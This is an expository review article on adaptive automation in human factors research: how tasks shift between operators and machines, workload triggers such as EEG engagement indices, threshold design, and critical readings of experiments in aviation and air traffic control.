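# Adaptive automation and co-adaptation: how shifting tasks between people and machines changes skill, awareness and trust

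## Dividing work between people and machines

In adaptive automation, the system changes its share of a job while the work is going on. It may take a task from a person who is falling behind, or hand one back to a person with little to do. Co-adaptation is the wider case, in which a person and a learning machine each change their behaviour in response to the other. Both belong to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Both are answers to the design question of which tasks should go to the person and which to the machine, known as function allocation. Research on allocations that change during operation began in aviation in the 1970s and has since spread to nuclear control rooms, neural interfaces and AI assistants.

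The usual definition of automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) note that the Commission's definition no longer mentions a person, because modern plants contain functions that nobody ever expected a person to perform.

### One job, five arrangements

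An operator on the ground might supervise four uncrewed aircraft as they search a stretch of coast for a missing boat. A person or a machine has to steer each aircraft, watch its fuel and engine readings, go through the camera pictures, choose which objects deserve a second pass and plot a way around bad weather. The operator's workload, the share of their mental capacity that the current tasks take up, is low while the aircraft are over empty sea but very high when two of them find something at the same time and a third loses oil pressure.

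Under manual control the operator does all of this. In practice they fly one aircraft properly and neglect three.

In static automation, designers decide in advance which tasks the machine does. For example, autopilots fly the routes and software marks objects that look like boats, while the operator does the rest. This division stays the same in quiet and busy periods, even though the autopilot itself reacts to changes in the wind.

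With adaptable automation, the division of work can change during the flight, but only on the operator's command. The operator might let the software handle all the pictures from one aircraft while they deal with the oil pressure, then take the pictures back. The drawback is that the operator has to notice that they need help and spend effort arranging it when they have the least to spare.

An adaptive system starts the change itself. For example, when pictures that nobody has looked at pile up, the software takes over the screening until the pile shrinks. That spares the operator the extra chore, but the job changes while they are doing it. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a joint retrospective by six researchers, still listed the relative merits of system-based and user-based adaptation among the unresolved issues.

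Co-adaptation adds learning on both sides. The software learns from the operator's choices which objects they bother to inspect, while the operator learns which objects the software reliably finds and stops looking for those. A month later both behave differently, and each has been adjusting to a partner that was itself changing. A merely adaptive system could apply the same rule for ten years. (Hancock also uses the word in a much broader sense, for the way human beings make tools and then change to suit them.)

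### What people do better and what machines do better

For a long time designers considered only the static case. Their best-known guide comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report that Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine other psychologists for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They wanted a general answer to who should do what in future air traffic control, and drew up eleven comparisons between people and the machines of the day.

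| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
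| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the Fitts list means engineers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. In the coastal search, this gives a sensible first division of work, in which the autopilots fly and the operator judges what the cameras have detected.

Some entries in the Fitts list are now out of date. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) pointed out that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and that computers already beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. Fitts and his co-authors had expected such changes, and wrote that nobody could foresee what engineers would one day build.

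The more serious weakness is that the list compares people in general with machines in general, and does so only once, during design. An operator may judge one picture better than the software does but judge twelve pictures worse, and the list does not account for how busy the operator is. William Rouse, the engineer whose work started research on adaptive allocation, later recalled his frustration with this approach. He observed that either a person or a computer could do many tasks acceptably, and asked why each task should be assigned "to only one performer".

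Other critics objected to comparing people and machines at all. Jordan argued in 1963 that once engineers describe a person's work in machine terms, they can eventually build a machine to do it, so the person will lose every comparison. Dekker and Woods went further in 2002 and rejected the idea that a machine can replace a person at one task while everything else stays the same. If software takes over the picture screening, for example, the operator has the new task of checking the software.

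De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They read it as a theory of which functions engineers actually automate, and it holds up fairly well on that reading because routine, repetitive work goes to machines while diagnosis and planning stay with people. They add that describing people and machines as partners does not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. This is a fair reply to the critics, but it does not answer Rouse's complaint, because a good description of how designers usually divide tasks does not help an operator who is overloaded for the next five minutes. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

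### How much is automated, and at which stage

The list also treats each function as belonging wholly to one side. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank replaced this division with a scale of ten levels of automation, ranked by how much authority the computer has. In the version researchers usually cite, the computer gives no help at the first level. At the second it offers a set of options, at the third it narrows them down, and at the fourth it recommends one. At the fifth it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at the sixth it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the seventh it acts first and then informs the person, at the eighth it informs them only on request, and at the ninth it does so only if the program's own rules call for it. At the tenth it acts without regard to the person.

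Small steps on such a scale can make a large difference. If the software has plotted a detour around a storm, at level five the aircraft keeps flying towards the storm until the operator approves the detour, while at level six it turns away unless the operator objects. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes McDaniel's comparable ten-level scale for military cockpits. It separates "consent automation", which waits for the pilot's agreement, from "monitored automation", which the pilot can watch but cannot change.

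A level of authority leaves open which part of the job the computer has authority over. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different level:

- acquiring information, such as pointing the cameras and collecting the pictures;
- analysing it, such as marking shapes that could be a boat;
- deciding, such as choosing which aircraft should go back for a second look;
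- acting, such as flying the second pass.

A search system might do the first two on its own and leave the last two entirely to the operator. Another might leave the operator to study the raw pictures, then fly any pass the operator orders. Both systems do about half the work, but the operator's job is quite different in each.

The degree of automation combines level and stage. By Wickens's definition, given in the retrospective by Hancock and colleagues, it rises when the machine has more authority and when that authority extends to later stages. Software that sorts pictures has a lower degree of automation than software that also picks the target and sends the aircraft. The definition can't always rank two systems, such as one with full authority over analysis and one that can only recommend a decision.

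O'Hara and Higgins use the term "degree of automation" to define adaptive automation more tightly, as a real-time change in that degree triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload. An adaptive system therefore does not have to take over a whole task. It might raise the automation of one stage of a task by one level for two minutes.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that more automation often makes the operator's job harder rather than easier. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room look after a continuous industrial process.

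She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate everything he can work out how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, an arbitrary collection not chosen to suit a person. These almost always include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which people learn and maintain through practice. Part of this skill is manual. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Without practice, fine control of force and timing declines most, so an expert who has spent long enough monitoring the automatic system may have become a beginner again. Such an operator has to wait to see the effect of each action and, if the plant responds oddly, cannot easily tell whether the cause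 is a fault in the plant or their own clumsiness.

The rest of the skill is knowledge of how the process behaves, which people need to diagnose a fault that no procedure covers. They learn this by acting on the process and seeing the result, and they recall it quickly if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would have no chance to acquire those skills.

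Even a well-practised operator needs to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers now call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has to step in within seconds of an alarm must act with very little of it.

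Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for an operator to stay aware of an automated process just by watching it. Vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth's in 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the company installed it because it makes those decisions faster and using more information than a person could.

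When the machine takes the routine work and the person keeps the rare hard cases, the person gets the least practice at the work that will matter most. Manual takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so it requires more skill than an ordinary day does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

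Much of this was already in the 1951 report, as de Winter and Dodou point out. Fitts and his co-authors warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill at flying by hand. They also thought people were so poor at monitoring that machines should generally monitor people instead. Bainbridge combined these ideas into a single mechanism. Her account is still an argument supported by scattered studies, and some parts are more certain than others. Almost by definition, people tend to take over when things are going badly, but researchers can only find out how fast skill fades, and in which tasks, by measuring it.

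### Letting the division vary with need

Bainbridge's trap depends on a fixed division of labour. Rouse, Chu and colleagues had already proposed a dynamic one in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a progress report to NASA for May to October 1976. By "dynamic" they meant that the allocation of decisions between pilot and computer should depend on the situation.

They treated the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random, like customers in a shop, and are handled by two very different and imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer. In their simulator, a volunteer steered an aircraft along a mapped route with a joystick while watching a row of dials for subsystems such as fuel and hydraulics. When a needle dropped, the volunteer typed in the subsystem's number and worked through a checklist to repair it. The experimenters could raise the workload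 by making failures more frequent.

Rouse's group wanted the cockpit computer to step in according to the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer itself, rather than follow one fixed policy as a static aid would. They looked to queueing theory for a rule. When switching a server on and off carries a penalty, a standard result is to switch it on when more than *M* customers are waiting and off again when the number falls to *m* or fewer. In the cockpit, the computer would start taking tasks when the pilot's backlog passed *M* and stop once it had shrunk to *m*. Rouse's earlier simulations had indicated that an adapting computer would improve the performance of the whole system, but the group had not yet run its experiments with pilots.

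Rouse restated the case in 1988, this time criticising the rigidity of computer aids in general. Designers still tended to computerise whatever they could and leave the rest to people, and many of the resulting aids went unused. Hancock describes Rouse's aim as getting conflicting intelligences to cooperate.

By then, researchers hoped adaptive automation would do much more than clear a backlog. Parasuraman and colleagues list the hopes that it would regulate workload and vigilance, maintain skill and keep the operator involved in the task. In the coastal search, the software would take over the pictures when two aircraft found something at once, and give them back when the aircraft were over empty water. The operator would then have enough to do to stay alert, would know what the cameras had been seeing, and would keep practising the judgement needed for a real sighting. In principle this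 answers Bainbridge almost point by point, but only if the system hands work back as readily as it takes it away.

The plan also depends on how people respond to the help. Trust is a person's expectation that the machine will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine, and it can occur without trust. An operator with no time to spare may leave the pictures to software that they do not trust. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that casts doubt on the idea of helping people when they are busy. The operators he described were willing to let the computer do most of the work of making assignments under light loads, but overrode it much more often under heavy loads. If that pattern is general, an adaptive system will offer help just when people are most inclined to refuse it, and it will be hard to avoid deciding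 who has the final say. Enstrom and Rouse added in 1977 that the person must know which tasks the computer is dealing with, and how. Otherwise the pair will fail in the way that human teams do when nobody is sure whose job something is.

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that design guidance in 1992 still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and experience with older systems, and that there was hardly any evidence on whether pilots could use adaptive aids efficiently in a cockpit.

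## How an adaptive system decides when to shift a task

Rouse's queueing rule used only the number of tasks waiting for the pilot. A computer can count these exactly, but a backlog appears only after the pilot has fallen behind. Many later designs therefore try to estimate operator state, meaning the person's current workload, attention or fatigue, and to shift tasks before performance drops.

### The control loop

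In the coastal search, an adaptive system would repeat the same loop every few seconds. It measures something, such as the number of unopened pictures, the operator's heart rate or the electrical activity of their brain. It then estimates workload, usually as a single number, and compares the estimate with a threshold. The software screens the pictures if the estimate is above the threshold, and the operator screens them if it is below. The next measurement partly reflects any change the system has just made.

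Estimating workload is the hard step, because no instrument measures it directly. Twelve pictures a minute may be comfortable at the start of a shift and too many by the end, so a system that only counts pictures will misjudge workload for part of the day.

### What can set off a shift

A trigger is the condition that makes an adaptive system shift a task between person and machine. Researchers usually sort triggers into five types: critical events, performance, physiological signals, models of the operator, and combinations of these.

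Critical events are situations that designers have marked as dangerous in advance. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, give examples from warships, such as an unidentified contact crossing a set distance, or a hostile missile coming within a certain range before the crew has engaged it. Distance indicates how much time is left to act, so the system can respond before the danger arrives, without anyone wearing a sensor. In 2016 the reactor designer NuScale Power told O'Hara and Higgins that it planned something similar. When a reactor shut down in an emergency, its alarm system would automatically silence alarms so that operators could concentrate on the important ones. However, critical events provide little information about the operators' condition, so a rested crew gets the same help as an exhausted one, and an operator struggling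 with fifty harmless contacts gets none. Designers also have to foresee every event that should trigger help.

A performance trigger shifts tasks according to a score of the operator's work. In a 2011 simulation with several uncrewed aircraft, Calhoun, Ward and Ruff combined scores on tasks such as image analysis into one number, and the system raised the level of automation when that number fell and lowered it when the number rose. This measures what the designers care about, but the score drops only after the work has got worse. An operator who works harder to handle a heavier load may show no drop until they can't keep it up. Scoring also requires a known right answer, such as which targets are hostile. A simulator has this on record, but at sea it may not be known until later.

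Experimenters often get around this with a secondary task, such as watching a gauge, which people do worse as the main job takes up more of their capacity. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this method unfeasible outside the laboratory because it gives a busy crew an artificial chore.

Physiological signals, such as brain activity, heart rhythm, pupil size and blinking, can be measured even when the operator is only watching a screen. They can reveal strain while performance is still good, but they lag because the body reacts only after the workload has risen. A strong signal may come from someone who is working hard and coping. Each operator also has to wear equipment and complete a calibration session.

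A model of the operator can predict further ahead. The winCrew tool, for example, calculates workload from moment to moment using the theory that people have several separate pools of mental capacity. Other models infer what the operator intends to do from the pattern of their actions. In the coastal search, a model could predict an overload four minutes before three aircraft reach a crowded harbour together. However, it predicts for a typical operator and will not account for one who slept badly. Somebody also has to build the model and revise it whenever the job changes.

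Hybrid methods combine several kinds of evidence. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design for warships, the crew and the computer each assess every contact, and the system stores both sets of conclusions. A growing difference between them suggests that the operator is falling behind, while the number and type of contacts indicate the workload. When the workload is too high, the computer takes over some of the contacts. The system also checks for any single contact that has become urgent without the operator dealing with it, because a distracted operator with little to do would never set off a workload trigger.

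When a system combines several measures, they can disagree. If brain activity indicates overload but the performance score is fine, the system needs a rule, set beforehand by its designers, for which measure to follow. Boeke and colleagues compared several measures in an uncrewed-aircraft simulation and recommended in 2015 that a secondary-task measure of workload should trigger the shift, with performance and physiology only adjusting it.

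### The engagement index

Much of the research on brain-triggered automation goes back to a system that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built at NASA and reported in 1995. It used the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A computer splits the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each. As people become more engaged in a task, the share of power in the beta band (13 to 22 cycles per second) tends to rise, while alpha (8 to 13) and theta (4 to 8) fall. The engagement index puts the three together:

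engagement index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The factor of 20 only sets the scale. With beta at 24% of the total power, alpha at 28% and theta at 20%, the index is 10. If the person's attention drops and the figures change to 18%, 32% and 28%, the index falls to 6.

Pope's group used the feedback loop to choose among several candidate ratios. Engagement should rise when a person does a task by hand and fall when they watch a machine do it. Under negative feedback, the system hands the task to the person when the index is low and automates it when the index is high. Each shift pushes the index back, so it should swing around a middle value in short, regular cycles. Positive feedback reverses the rule, automating the task when engagement is already low, which lowers it further, and leaving the person in manual control when engagement is high. The index should then stay high or low for long,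 irregular periods, with fewer shifts. A ratio unrelated to the task would behave the same way under both rules. Of the ratios tested, beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta differed most clearly between the two rules.

Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, describes a flaw in this first version. The system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level, so it would take the task away from a drowsy person whose index rose slightly. Later versions compared the index with the person's own baseline.

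The brain signal itself may not have contributed anything. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control on a fixed schedule, and their six pilots tracked best when the switches came every 15 seconds. A system that switches often might therefore help people even if its timing were arbitrary.

Prinzel tested this with 36 students in three groups of twelve. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting occasional high tones among low ones. In the adaptive group, a computer calculated the index over the last 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds and switched the tracking task according to whether the index was above or below the student's baseline. Each student in the yoked group got the same switches at the same times as one member of the adaptive group, regardless of their own brain activity. The third group got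 about as many switches, in a random order. Every student did one 16-minute trial under negative feedback and one under positive feedback, or with the switches from such a trial.

| Average over both trials | Adaptive | Yoked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Rated workload | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The adaptive group's advantage came from the negative-feedback trial, where it had less tracking error and lower rated workload than any other combination of group and trial. The group also counted the tones more accurately in that trial than under positive feedback, so its better tracking did not come from neglecting the tones. Time spent in manual control did not differ significantly between the two kinds of trial. The number of switches was also matched, so their timing is the best remaining explanation for the advantage.

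The number of switches also supports the index. The system switched about 69 times per trial under negative feedback and 51 times under positive feedback. If the task had not affected the index, it should have crossed the baseline about equally often under both. Prinzel also reports that under negative feedback the index averaged about 8 in manual control and more than 11 in automatic. This is weaker evidence because the system chose manual control whenever the index was low.

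O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment with the same task, EEG trigger, three groups and results as Prinzel's, but credit it to "Sebok et al. (2003)", which is not in their reference list. The study is almost certainly Prinzel's, probably a version that he and his colleagues published in a journal in 2003, so it can't be counted as an independent replication.

A second yoked test, by several of the researchers who had developed the method with Prinzel, had different results. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used the same index to switch the tracking task, but participants also had to manage fuel levels, catch failures in an automatic monitoring system and remember the readings on surrounding gauges. Among the 36 people in the analysis, the adaptive and yoked groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel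 management, monitoring or rated workload, though tracking error was slightly higher in the adaptive group. The only benefit was better situation awareness among people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency.

Bailey's experiment had about 18 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, though probably not one as large as the workload difference Prinzel found. The extra tasks may also have weakened the effect of switching one of them. The baselines differed too, because Prinzel recorded his while people sat quietly and Bailey's team recorded theirs during 20 minutes of practice. The two experiments show that a brain signal can time shifts better than chance in a simple task, but they don't show that the advantage holds in a job with several parts.

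### Thresholds and holding times

Sixty-nine switches in 16 minutes is one every 14 seconds. In Bailey's experiment the tracking task stayed automatic for an average of only 10 seconds at a time. Negative feedback should produce short cycles, and Pope's group treated them as a sign that the index worked. But they would be a serious nuisance for somebody who has to keep track of which pictures they are responsible for. O'Hara and Higgins warn that a measurement drifting back and forth across a single setpoint, or "invoking threshold", could change the allocation every few seconds and disrupt the work. They consider physiological signals especially prone to this because such signals change so fast.

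Suppose the search system calculates a workload index from 0 to 100 every five seconds. Under a simple rule, the software screens the pictures whenever the index is above 60. Under an alternative rule, it starts screening at 65 or above and stops at 50 or below, with a minimum holding time of 30 seconds once it has started. This invented example applies both rules to the same readings.

| Seconds | Index | One threshold | Two thresholds and a holding time |
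|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | Operator | Operator |
| 5 | 61 | Software | Operator |
| 10 | 58 | Operator | Operator |
| 15 | 63 | Software | Operator |
| 20 | 59 | Operator | Operator |
| 25 | 66 | Software | Software |
| 30 | 58 | Operator | Software |
| 35 | 48 | Operator | Software |
| 40 | 62 | Software | Software |
| 45 | 57 | Operator | Software |
| 50 | 49 | Operator | Software |
| 55 | 47 | Operator | Operator |

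The single threshold changes the allocation eight times in under a minute, while the alternative rule changes it twice. The gap between 50 and 65, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents small fluctuations from changing the allocation. Rouse's queueing rule already had such a gap. The holding time keeps the brief dip at 35 seconds from ending the help after ten seconds.

The gap between the thresholds also has to allow for the effect of the help. Suppose that screening by software lowers the index by 10 points. An operator whose index reaches 66 gets help, and the index drops to 56, although the work is as heavy as before. If the lower threshold were 60, the system would remove the help, the index would return to 66 and the cycle would start again. With the lower threshold at 50, the help stays until the work eases. So the gap should be wider than the drop the help causes. Designers can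 find the size of that drop only by measuring the index with the help on and off.

A steadier system responds more slowly. At five seconds the index was 61, and if the operator really was overloaded then, the two-threshold rule left them without help for another 20 seconds. A holding time can also keep people in the wrong arrangement, for instance if the software begins to miss boats. Designers would need to let a critical event end the holding time early.

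### EEG-triggered air traffic control

The best test of a brain-triggered system in realistic work comes from the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) recruited twelve student air traffic controllers who were finishing three years of training. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. An algorithm then selected the features of the student's EEG recordings that best separated hard from easy traffic, choosing among theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back. The researchers then set a threshold for each student that balanced missed overloads against false alarms.

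During the test, the system analysed overlapping two-second pieces of signal and averaged the results over the last 30 seconds. Together with controllers and human factors specialists, the researchers chose 30 seconds as a compromise between a prompt reading and a display that changes too often. The averaging causes a delay. If workload jumped from well below the threshold to equally far above it, the average would take about 15 seconds to cross the threshold.

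The system did not take any aircraft away from the controllers. When the index was high, it changed their radar display in four ways:

- it showed only critical alerts;
- it highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio;
- it made collision warnings more conspicuous by animating them;
- it hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector.

Each student worked two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without. In each, traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The display changes came on more often in heavy traffic than in light (p = 0.04). The students' reaction times, adjusted for the number of aircraft they handled, were better with the adaptive display (p = 0.045). The EEG index rose significantly from light to heavy traffic only without the adaptive display. The students rated their workload lower with the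 adaptive display, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that the ratings confirm the EEG result.

These results are encouraging for a realistic task but far from conclusive. The researchers ran seven comparisons on twelve people at the 5% level, and the significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.045. None would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study also had no yoked group and no condition in which the improved display stayed on throughout. Hiding irrelevant aircraft may help controllers at any time, in which case the brain signal contributed nothing to their reaction times. Unlike Prinzel's design, this one could not separate the value of the help from the value of its timing.

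### When a high reading is ambiguous

Suppose the search operator's index jumps from 50 to 72. Two aircraft have just found something, and the operator is on the radio to the lifeboat crew, describing a child's life jacket in the water. The operator may be overloaded, or distressed but handling everything well. The reading may also come partly from talking, because scalp electrodes pick up electrical activity from the face and jaw muscles. O'Hara and Higgins list both emotion and speech among the things that can distort physiological measures of workload.

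Software can remove some of this noise. Because controllers talk and move as part of their job, Aricò and colleagues corrected for blinks and discarded any stretch of signal with an implausibly large voltage or a sudden jump. But discarding signal leaves the system with the least data when the operator is talking most. Speech also takes up some of the operator's capacity, so an operator who is directing a lifeboat has less left for pictures.

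A brain signal alone is not enough to identify the right explanation, so the system needs other evidence. If unopened pictures are piling up, overload is likely. If the operator is opening them as fast as before, the high reading more probably reflects effort or distress, and taking the task away could add to the disruption. If the index drops as soon as the radio call ends, speech was probably part of the cause, and a rule that waits 20 seconds before shifting the task avoids an unnecessary change.

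If it is still unclear whether the operator needs help, the choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Hiding contacts outside the search area does little harm if the operator turns out to be fine. Deciding for the operator whether an object is a person is a much bigger step, and a single ambiguous signal does not justify it.

### How accurate the estimates are

The algorithm in the air traffic study distinguished easy traffic from hard with an average accuracy of 75%, varying by about 10 points between students. It was trained on nine-tenths of the data from the two calibration samples and tested on the rest. Consecutive pieces of signal overlapped almost completely, so the test data may have closely resembled the training data, and the 75% figure could overstate the algorithm's accuracy.

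It would also mean less in ordinary work, because the calibration data were half easy and half hard. Suppose an operator is overloaded for only 10 minutes in every 100, and the system correctly classifies 75% of both overloaded and normal minutes. It will flag 7.5 overloaded minutes and 22.5 normal ones, so three in four of its interventions will be unnecessary. For half of its interventions to be correct while it still catches 75% of overloaded minutes, the system could wrongly flag only about one normal minute in twelve.

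Studies of narrower problems have reported higher accuracy. In 1994 Humphrey and Kramer distinguished two levels of workload with 90% accuracy, using between 1 and 11 seconds of data on event-related potentials, the brain's responses to particular events such as a tone. Their participants monitored displays and did mental arithmetic. The researchers chose which conditions to compare after seeing how people had performed in them, whereas an operator's workload does not fall into two such levels.

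Carrying an estimate over to other tasks has proved difficult, and even two flying tasks can need different measures. The P300 is a well-studied response that appears about a third of a second after a rare event that a person is watching or listening for. In a flight simulator in 1987, Kramer, Sirevaag and Braune found that the P300 to occasional tones shrank as the flying got harder. In simulated landings in 1994, Fowler found no strong link between the size of the P300 and how well people flew, although its delay did follow their performance. Prinzel also cites a team that failed to reproduce its own earlier result.

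Transferring a system to other people is less of a problem only because designers avoid doing it. Prinzel, Bailey and Aricò all calibrated their systems on the person who would use them, shortly before the test and on the same equipment. Their results therefore don't show how a system would perform for a new operator without calibration, or for the same operator a month later. In their review for the US Army, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) still treated monitoring a pilot's physiology as a promising next step, and noted that current systems often leave the pilot to select the automation by hand.

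## Effects on performance and workload

Even a well-timed shift of tasks is worth making only if the person and the machine then do better than they would under a fixed division of work. An experiment that compares adaptive automation with no automation cannot show this, because almost any useful automation will beat none.

### What to compare adaptive help with

Suppose researchers run the coastal search under four arrangements and count how many of the boats the operators find. The figures are invented.

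| Arrangement | Boats found |
|---|---|
| Manual: the operator screens every picture | 50% |
| Static: the software always screens them | 70% |
| Yoked: the software switches on and off at times copied from another operator's session | 66% |
| Adaptive: the software switches on when this operator is overloaded | 75% |

The adaptive group beats the manual group by 25 points, but 20 of those come from having the software at all. Comparing the adaptive group with the yoked group, as in Prinzel's experiment, isolates the effect of timing, which is 9 points. The advantage over static automation is only 5 points, because badly timed intermittent help is 4 points worse than constant help, and good timing must first make up that loss.

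A rescue service deciding what to buy needs to know how adaptive automation compares with static automation. An engineer testing whether the trigger works needs to compare the adaptive group with a yoked group, which gets the same schedule of automation regardless of its own state. A manual group is still useful because equal scores in the adaptive and static groups could mean that neither kind of automation helps.

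The static group also has to get the same kind of aid. In a 2012 driving simulation by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, an adaptive system alerted drivers when they drifted out of position, while the non-adaptive system showed their lane position on a display. Drivers kept to their lane better with the adaptive system. But O'Hara and Higgins point out that alerts attract attention in a way that a display does not, so the alerts may have worked better for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

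### Gains over unaided work

One of the largest reported gains comes from a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell. Participants controlled four simulated uncrewed aircraft and used a set of rules to choose which targets to bomb. A computer estimated each person's workload from brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system slowed the targets down to give people more time to evaluate them, and moved messages about the condition of the aircraft to where people could reach them faster.

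Performance was 50% better with the aid than without it. Slower targets would presumably help anyone at any time, so the 50% combines the benefit of an easier task with any benefit from the timing of the aid.

Itoh and Inagaki's 2014 study of collision avoidance also had no group with static support, so we can't tell how much of the benefit it found came from adaptation. It compared no support with three kinds of support, each triggered by the distance to a passing vehicle and the driver's steering. The strongest kind, which overrode the driver and steered the car to safety, worked best, but drivers rated it less acceptable than the other two.

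### A test with all three conditions

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared manual, static and adaptive conditions. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute missions with an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. They identified targets that the aircraft detected, sent the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved.

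In the manual missions, software never took over the identification of targets. In the static missions, it took over halfway through, whatever the person's performance. In the adaptive missions, it took over halfway through only if the person had detected fewer than two of the four map changes up to then. The table gives the averages after the halfway point, along with people's ratings of their workload on a scale up to 100.

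| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Rated workload | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

With adaptive automation, people detected significantly more map changes and had a significantly lower workload than with static automation, but they did not do significantly better on the questions. They also answered more radio calls correctly. The improvement in detecting changes works out to about 35%, close to the 34% in the paper's discussion but well below the 54% in its results section.

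However, the adaptive and static conditions hardly differed in the automation people received. Each person completed four adaptive missions, and the software stayed off in only four of the 64 total, all under light load. In the other 60, it took over at the same moment as in the static missions. Excluding the people who had a mission without the software did not change the statistical results.

Better timing therefore cannot explain a gap of 15 points. With only sixteen people, the gap might be due to chance, but the workload difference was highly significant (p < 0.001). The procedure might also have differed between conditions in a way the paper does not describe, such as in what people knew about their condition. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence for adaptation, even though the experiment had the right groups.

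Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive help evens out performance. Under light load, the thirteen people who got the aid caught up with the three who had scored too well to receive it. The aid probably helped them, but each score was based on only four events, so it moved in steps of 25 points, and people selected for a low score on such a short test tend to do better on the next one even without help.

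### Timing or mere change

The performance-triggered system that Calhoun, Ward and Ruff tested in 2011 also did better than static automation. People analysed images more successfully with it, rated their workload as lower and felt more aware of the situation. Results on the other main tasks were also better, although not all the differences were significant. In a 2012 follow-up covering both image analysis and decisions, people were again faster and more accurate with adaptive automation, but the differences in workload and awareness were not significant.

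The same research group then considered whether a change in the level of automation might instead help simply by renewing people's attention. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) varied the level according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

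This weakens the case for the trigger but is not conclusive, because the level changed more often in the performance-based group and the extra interruptions may have cancelled out a benefit from better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked experiment to rule this out, though earlier yoked EEG studies had produced conflicting results on the same question.

A 2014 study by Miller, Miller and Calhoun suggests that how the trigger is calculated may matter less to performance than to comfort. They compared a trigger score that treated all tasks equally with one that gave more weight to frequent and important tasks. People found the changes less disruptive with the weighted score, but neither performance nor rated workload differed significantly.

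### When the workload rises

Adaptive automation should be most useful when the work becomes heavy, and several experiments have tested this by changing the workload during a mission. In a 2010 study by Cosenzo and colleagues, students supervised a ground robot while detecting threats and watching a map for changes. The adaptive system set its level of automation according to the number of targets on the display. When that number rose, threat detection suffered less with adaptive automation or no automation than with static automation. Adaptation therefore avoided a disadvantage of the static system without clearly improving on manual work.

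When the number fell again, the adaptive condition was better than both others. Neither detection of map changes nor workload differed between conditions in either direction. Cosenzo's team suspected that even the light condition had been too demanding for a workload difference to appear.

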